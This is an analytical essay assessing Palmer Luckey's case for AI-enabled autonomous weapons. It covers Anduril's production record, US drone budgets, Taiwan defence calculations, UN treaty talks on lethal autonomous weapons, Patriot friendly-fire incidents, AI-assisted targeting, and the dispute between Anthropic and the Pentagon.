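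Anduril's record at sea over the past year is mixed. The US Navy chose the company to develop an extra-large underwater drone in March 2026, after what Fletcher (2026) calls the longest demonstration of such a vehicle (*US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*). In August Anduril left its Seattle shipyard after the Navy cancelled a programme for uncrewed warships (Cook, 2026, *Anduril exits Seattle shipyard following canceled Navy program*). In September Iran seized one of Anduril's older underwater drones near the Strait of Hormuz, when it was already "dead in the water" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*). In October Anduril and the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai successfully ran an uncrewed vessel with Lattice off California (Naval News, 2026, *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy*),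 but the companies' own demonstration is an easier test than a Navy exercise, let alone a war.

The headset that Luckey praised on stage has fared worst. Microsoft developed it for the Army as the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a programme worth up to $22 billion, and Anduril took over in 2025. The Army will field none of the units built. Because Microsoft designed that hardware, the outcome is weak evidence about Anduril's engineering. A successor programme continues, and *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) lists a $159 million Army contract for Anduril to develop a new night-vision and mixed-reality system. Soldiers do not yet have the shared view with robots that Luckey described.

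### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

The Pentagon had Luckey's idea before he gave the talk. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, that others cost too much or took too long to build, and that officials had struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different manufacturers. Anduril was one of three companies the Pentagon had hired to develop such software. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator's work.

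The plans have since grown enormously. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that the budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Hegseth wants roughly another $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The $53.6 billion breaks down as follows:

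| Purpose | Request, in billions |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 |
| Defences against enemy drones | $14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 |

Less than a tenth would go to collaborative autonomy, the part closest to what Lattice does. Officials seem committed to the rest. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported in June that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if Congress refused a $350 billion reconciliation bill for defence.

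The Army's part of the initiative is a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or about $2,900 each. Drones at that price have short ranges, and a pilot usually flies them. They could help troops defending a beach, but American units in Japan or on Guam could not use them against a Chinese fleet. The Army expected tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In October Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of attack drones "this year", which matches the Army's schedule only if he meant the fiscal year that had just begun. He has set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes severe "technical and structural bottlenecks" in getting drones to the forces.

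### Ford's bombers and Anduril's factory

Luckey's figure of one B-24 every 63 minutes is about right for Ford's Willow Run plant at its best. The plant made 428 bombers in August 1944, its record month, which matches his figure if the assembly lines ran for about 450 hours. But Ford had broken ground in April 1941, more than three years earlier. It finished its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942, and early production went so badly that people nicknamed the plant "Will It Run?". The plant employed about 42,000 workers at its peak.

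Anduril's Ohio factory, Arsenal-1, has roughly kept pace with the early part of that schedule. The company announced the site in January 2025 and completed the first Fury there in July 2026 (Shillcock, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*, 2026). The factory's scale is nowhere near Ford's. It had more than 300 employees in October, against a plan for more than 4,000 jobs by 2035 (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026). Anduril says the production line can deliver up to 150 aircraft a year (The Jerusalem Post, *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*). At its peak, Ford's Willow Run plant made that many in eleven days. Anduril plans to make other weapons in Ohio too, and smaller ones should be quicker to build, but the factory's output so far is still a long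 way from the millions Luckey talks about.

JobsOhio, the state's development corporation, also helped fund the factory with a $310 million grant to Anduril. The grant fits poorly with Luckey's account of a company that takes risks with its investors' money.

Ford could buy nearly everything it needed from American suppliers, but Albergotti points out that the supply chains for building many things entirely in the United States don't really exist today. Anduril has tried to fill one gap by making its own solid rocket motors, which propel many missiles. One exploded at its Mississippi test site in mid-2026. The company called the explosion routine, but Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, reports that insiders say the schedule is slipping.

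### China can build drones too

A larger problem with the wartime comparison is that the United States was the world's leading manufacturer in 1944, and China is now. China produces nearly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about 17 percent. If cheap autonomous weapons favour the country with more factories, they favour China. One Chinese company, DJI, sells most of the world's civilian drones, and American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries, motors and magnets. When China sanctioned the American manufacturer Skydio in October 2024, Skydio had to ration its customers to one battery per drone.

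But to invade Taiwan, China must carry an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, in ships that take years to build, while a defender only has to sink enough of those ships. Ukraine, which had hardly any navy left, used sea drones and missiles to push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. It has also shown that a country can make weapons in large numbers while fighting a larger industrial power. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that 96 percent of the million drones it sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, though many contained Chinese parts.

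The number of weapons the defender needs depends heavily on how often they hit. In the base runs of the CSIS war game, China lost an average of 138 ships. If sinking each ship takes three hits, the defender needs 414 hits. That would take about 830 launches if half the weapons hit, but more than 4,000 if only 10 percent do. These rough figures leave out weapons that China destroys before launch, and a drone that can cripple a large ship costs far more than $2,900. Even so, the defender needs thousands of suitable weapons and does not have to match the number of China's drones.

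This makes Luckey's plan more plausible but weakens the "only" in his premise. Ukraine's pilots flew most of its drones by remote control, and in the CSIS game conventional missiles did much of the damage to the invasion fleet. Autonomy could help under jamming. The evidence so far supports buying many more anti-ship weapons, but there is weaker evidence that AI has to direct them.

China would also use drones to hunt for launchers and use up Taiwan's interceptors. It could launch them from its coast, while American replacements would have to cross an ocean under attack, so the defenders would depend heavily on whatever was in place when the war began.

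### What has reached Taiwan

Taiwan's army told Reuters in November 2025 that it had received 131 Anduril drones that year. Luckey had travelled to Taiwan in August with the first batch of Altius drones. The 131 drones would score between 13 and 20 hits at the rates Anduril gave for many drones in the early fighting in Ukraine. Their warheads are too small to sink a large warship. Taiwan has also unveiled a version of Anduril's Barracuda-500, a low-cost autonomous cruise missile, and presented it as the first missile it has made jointly with an American company.

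Larger deliveries depend on Washington. A $14 billion arms package has waited months for Trump's approval, and after meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026 he called it a "very good negotiating chip". In Taipei that September, Luckey told reporters that the delay was "definitely affecting the business", but would not say which Anduril products it was holding up (Blanchard, 2026, *Defence firm Anduril says US delay on Taiwan arms sales*). He was sympathetic to Trump, who he said had to consider what China might do to American consumers in return. China could retaliate through its control of rare earths, which technology companies need.

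So Luckey himself has described an obstacle that better software can't remove. His second scenario assumes that allied governments stationed the weapons in time, and China can punish them for doing so without attacking. On the same visit, he urged Taiwan to produce more of its own weapons and to export them, so that foreign demand would help sustain its industry (Focus Taiwan, *Anduril founder urges Taiwan to expand defense production, exports*, 2026). That would make Taiwan less dependent on a president's approval.

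### Imagined wars as evidence

Robin Vanderborght and Anna Nadibaidze, who study military technology and international politics, object to the way Luckey makes his case. Their essay *Demonstrating the Future of War*, published on the international law site Opinio Juris in November 2025, opens with the TED talk and then turns to the promotional videos of Anduril, Palantir and similar companies. They argue that invented scenarios and polished digital demonstrations let companies claim "epistemic authority", meaning that the audience comes to treat them as the people who know what future war will be like.

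In their account, the companies say military AI is strategically necessary because only fast, networked masses of machines can win the next war, and morally necessary because authoritarian states will otherwise take the lead. Luckey makes both arguments in his talk. The demonstrations leave out civilians and the destruction of their homes, so that war looks clean and precise.

The criticism of the talk is largely fair. Luckey's replay of the invasion leaves out civilians, though the island has 23 million people. He mentioned a school bus full of children in the conversation afterwards, but as an argument for using AI. The replay also includes no failures, such as a boat idling or a drone missing its target.

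Luckey wrote both of his scenarios to end the way his argument required. The war in the CSIS game was imaginary too, which is not a fault in itself, but its outcome followed from fixed rules.

Vanderborght and Nadibaidze are less convincing on how the weapons perform than on how they are advertised. They cite the destruction in Gaza as evidence that AI has given Israel more powerful means of violence rather than precise ones. That example concerns one army's use of decision-support systems, and is little evidence of whether an interceptor can hit a missile over the Taiwan Strait. Anduril's publicity also isn't always polished. In November 2025 the company posted a video, captioned "developmental learnings", of its new Omen drone crashing into the dirt.

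Luckey's financial interest matters most where he or his customers control the evidence. Anyone can look up the shipbuilding ratio and confirm it, but few people can check his March 2025 statement that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", because Ukraine keeps the results secret and Anduril has published flight hours instead of success rates. A seller has reason to exaggerate such a claim, so it deserves little weight until an independent source confirms it.

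His motive is irrelevant to arguments that don't rely on his word, such as the case for cheap weapons, which Horowitz and Jones also make. The company's critics may also have motives. Schimpf told Albergotti that established contractors were "gonna fight dirty", and Anduril suspected competitors of supplying the November stories. Even if they did, the main incidents were real. Anduril acknowledged in its reply that the boats had needed a tow and that a Ghost X had spun out of control.

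## The case against restricting autonomous weapons

Luckey argued on stage against ruling out autonomous weapons as a class, which the United States has never done. The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy from 2012 that the Biden administration revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to approve each attack. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect a crewed ship or base from incoming missiles.

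Because the directive is internal policy, an administration can rewrite it without Congress. In June 2026, Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The Pentagon had published nothing by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules in 2021 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, but the rules would limit their targets and where and for how long they operate, and would require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric,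 again called for a binding treaty in August.

Most of the weapons in Luckey's second scenario could be legal under these rules in some form. His interceptors attack missiles and bombers, and his drone warships would presumably attack other ships. But a robotic sentry that shot soldiers without a human decision would be illegal. Submarines out of radio contact and AI pilots in dogfights would be harder cases, since nobody could supervise them closely.

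### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text was weaker than earlier drafts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also draws on the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects and removed language requiring the weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably".

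The convention's review conference in November was the chance to start negotiating a treaty. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for a strict mandate, and an Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027. The United States preferred to leave controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

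Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the wording was weakened overnight. By about 3:30 on the last morning of the UN talks, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules.

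The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and large majorities have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons, though these are not binding. In November 2023, the United States voted for one such resolution, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In a committee vote two years later, 156 states voted in favour and five against. The United States joined Russia in opposing that resolution, and China abstained again. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a similar majority in another vote.

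China says it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it expands its own abilities by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little under the ban it describes.

### The mine and the school bus

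At Pepperdine University in 2024, Luckey asked where the moral high ground was in a mine that can't recognise a school bus. Neither the Red Cross proposal nor existing law would forbid giving a mine a sensor so that it can recognise a bus and hold fire. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so better discrimination can only help a weapon comply. Campaigners oppose letting the mine decide to kill people.

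Luckey compares a smart mine with a dumb one but doesn't consider laying neither. Most governments chose neither for anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans these mines, and more than 160 states still belong to it. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines, including the kind that a bus or a tank would trigger. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Recent withdrawals from the mine-ban convention support Luckey's argument. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all because of the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. If governments are going to lay mines anyway, it is better that the mines can recognise civilians. Luckey did not mention that governments could also use a system like the US Army's Spider, which replaces a mine's tripwire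 with a soldier who watches sensors and decides whether to fire.

### Remote control and jamming

Luckey is right that large wars do not allow one operator per weapon if all the weapons must act at once. But attack drones usually fly one after another, so a pilot who has lost one can launch the next. In the rough calculation above, sinking 138 Chinese ships took about 4,140 launches if only a tenth of the weapons hit, and far fewer if more did. If each pilot could make eight attacks a day, about 520 pilots could make all 4,140 launches in one day. The argument for automatic fire is much stronger in missile defence, because dozens of missiles may arrive within minutes.

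Jamming can disrupt remote control, and it affected Anduril's own drones in Ukraine. Both armies there have found partial solutions that keep a human choosing the target. One is a drone that trails a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the video and can't be jammed by radio. These drones typically have a range of 10 to 20 kilometres, though some fly further, and they still need pilots.

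Another answer is terminal guidance, in which a pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A person still decides what to attack. Luckey's choice between remote control and full autonomy leaves out this middle course, although his own company's Bolt-M is usually operated this way.

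Neither method works for attacking a fleet far from shore. A fibre cannot reach across most of the Taiwan Strait, and terminal guidance does not help if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target. Weapons that search for warships by themselves could be valuable there, but identification would still be difficult, because China has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries. A weapon would have to distinguish a ferry full of soldiers, which is a lawful target, from an identical one full of civilian passengers.

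### What is already out of Pandora's box

Luckey's history is broadly right, but his robotic sentries would work in very different conditions from the radar-seeking missiles and ship defences he named.

| Weapon | Target | Setting | Time acting alone | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | A transmitting radar | Around enemy air defences | Usually minutes | Little or none after launch |
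| Aegis in automatic mode, close-in guns | Incoming missiles and aircraft | The air around a warship | Seconds per attack, though the mode can stay on for longer | The crew can stop it |
| Luckey's robotic sentry | A landing force, if the sentry fires by itself | A beach that may have civilians on it | Unspecified, possibly days | Unspecified |

The law forbids attacking anyone who has surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. An autonomous sentry would have to recognise such people, a problem that doesn't arise for weapons that target only radars. Long experience with ship defences provides little evidence of whether a sentry could do this.

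Governments have also regulated autonomous weapons before. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored naval contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. In 1995 the parties to the convention now under discussion in Geneva banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. Both cases count against Luckey's claim that it is too late to restrict autonomous weapons, though he has a point that no state is likely to give up automatic missile defence.

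Even that defence has killed friendly forces. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. In April another Patriot unit killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the system was set to fire automatically.

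The Patriot was supposed to hit missiles, and people supervised it, so it belongs with the weapons Luckey considers uncontroversial. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few real targets, even a low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone.

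The Tornado case is evidence against human approval as well as automation. A person approved that shot, but a minute was too little time to question the computer. Luckey's interceptors would launch within seconds, into airspace that allied aircraft and perhaps airliners also use.

### Do rivals want a ban?

In 2024 Luckey claimed that America's adversaries were waging a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into giving up AI weapons. Russia did nearly the opposite, voting against the resolutions and refusing to accept even the word "negotiate" in Geneva. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that seven democracies led the push for a quick treaty: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. China's support for a ban that would barely affect its own forces fits Luckey's suspicion somewhat better,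 but that support is public and does not show a secret campaign.

Luckey's premise that rivals will build these weapons anyway is much stronger than the claim about a campaign. Russia's conduct supports that premise, and a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting that its owner can change in minutes.

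That is a good reason to doubt that a treaty would restrain Russia, but it does not show that the United States needs every kind of autonomous weapon Russia has. The defence of Taiwan depends mostly on sinking ships and stopping missiles. The United States could refuse to build machines that choose to kill individual people and lose little of its ability to do either, whatever its rivals do. It would lose more if it promised that humans would constantly supervise its anti-ship weapons, even under jamming. Luckey used his argument about rivals against restrictions in general, but it is much stronger against some than others.

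### Precision, Maven and Minab

Luckey's claim that AI reduces collateral damage has some logic. He argued in 2024 that an army whose guided weapons cannot get through jamming may have to use larger bombs. Terminal guidance can let a small warhead destroy a target that would otherwise require a large one. But guidance only helps a weapon reach its target, and a person or system still has to choose the right target.

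Maven is an example of AI helping with that choice. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage. Now built by Palantir, it combines intelligence and proposes targets, but people authorise the strikes. InternetUA reports that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

One American strike in that war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human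 makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, the company's model had played.

Minab is therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons, and nobody outside the investigation can say how much AI contributed. If the intelligence was out of date, better software might have caught the error. But the strike shows why accurate weapons do not by themselves protect civilians, since an accurate missile will destroy a school if its operators aim it at one.

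### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

Rather than ban autonomous weapons, Luckey would ask whether each use is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it. The law can make the second condition hard to meet. A state owes reparations for its forces' violations, but a war crime usually requires intent, and a commander who used an approved weapon in good faith may not have committed one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave no one who can fairly be blamed. Luckey did not explain who would be responsible if an autonomous sentry shot a fisherman.

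The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a fuller case for such weapons in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which is about autonomous weapons in general. He argues that a machine does not decide anything in the human sense, because people determine what kinds of targets it will attack. He also argues that soldiers are afraid, angry and subject to many biases that training hardly corrects. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, Heller sees no good reason to forbid it on principle.

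One of Luckey's examples supports Heller. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but under stress the crew believed it was descending to attack.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who work on the ethics of war, replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), which is also not about Luckey. They argue that choosing categories of target in advance is different from deciding to kill someone. Heller concedes that nobody can know beforehand every target the weapon will attack. Schwarz and Renic also reject his comparison with CAPTOR, an American naval mine that fired a torpedo at submarines, because AI weapons would identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. This is also a good reply to Luckey's example of sea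 mines.

Their other main objection is that Heller compares real, flawed humans with machines as their makers describe them. His evidence that software can recognise weapons is a promotional video in which a company claims nearly 95 percent certainty for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Suppose a sentry were 95 percent accurate, and 50 of the 1,000 people near a beach were armed attackers. It would correctly flag about 48 attackers, but it would also flag about 48 of the other 950 people, so half of those it flagged would be harmless. That share depends on the setting as well as the sentry's accuracy, and would fall to zero if only invaders were on the beach.

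Schwarz and Renic are right that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. They are less persuasive when they argue that a machine should not kill however well it performs, since people who survived because a machine was used would have reason to disagree. Their description of Maven also weakens the case for relying on a person in charge. An operator can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a pattern they quote as a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" That operator is formally responsible but can hardly judge each attack. Luckey's test needs to count this as a failure, because otherwise almost any use of force would pass.

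### Who sets the limits?

Anthropic raised the question of who should apply such a test in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human oversight. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply to the government's pressure: "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." Amodei said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help improve it.

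The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for companies from hostile countries. A federal appeals court upheld the label 2–1 in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

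Luckey sided with the Pentagon. In an interview in March he said that decisions about military AI belong "in the hands of the people", through their elected government, and that a defence company that is stricter than the law in choosing its customers is asking for a "corporatocracy". His worry is reasonable, because if an army depends on a supplier that can forbid particular uses, an unelected executive can limit what a president does in a war.

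But Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two uses, and the government could still buy from other companies. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon reached agreements with the Pentagon. Congress had not decided that the military needed fully autonomous weapons from Anthropic. The limits on such weapons are mostly in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself, so leaving the matter to elected government currently means leaving it largely to the president and his appointees.

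Luckey's position in March is also hard to reconcile with his talk. At TED he asked people to judge each use of AI in weapons separately. Amodei did that for one use, concluded that the technology was not ready, and refused to supply it. If only the government may make that judgement, the engineers who know best how often their systems fail can advise against a use but have no right to refuse to take part.
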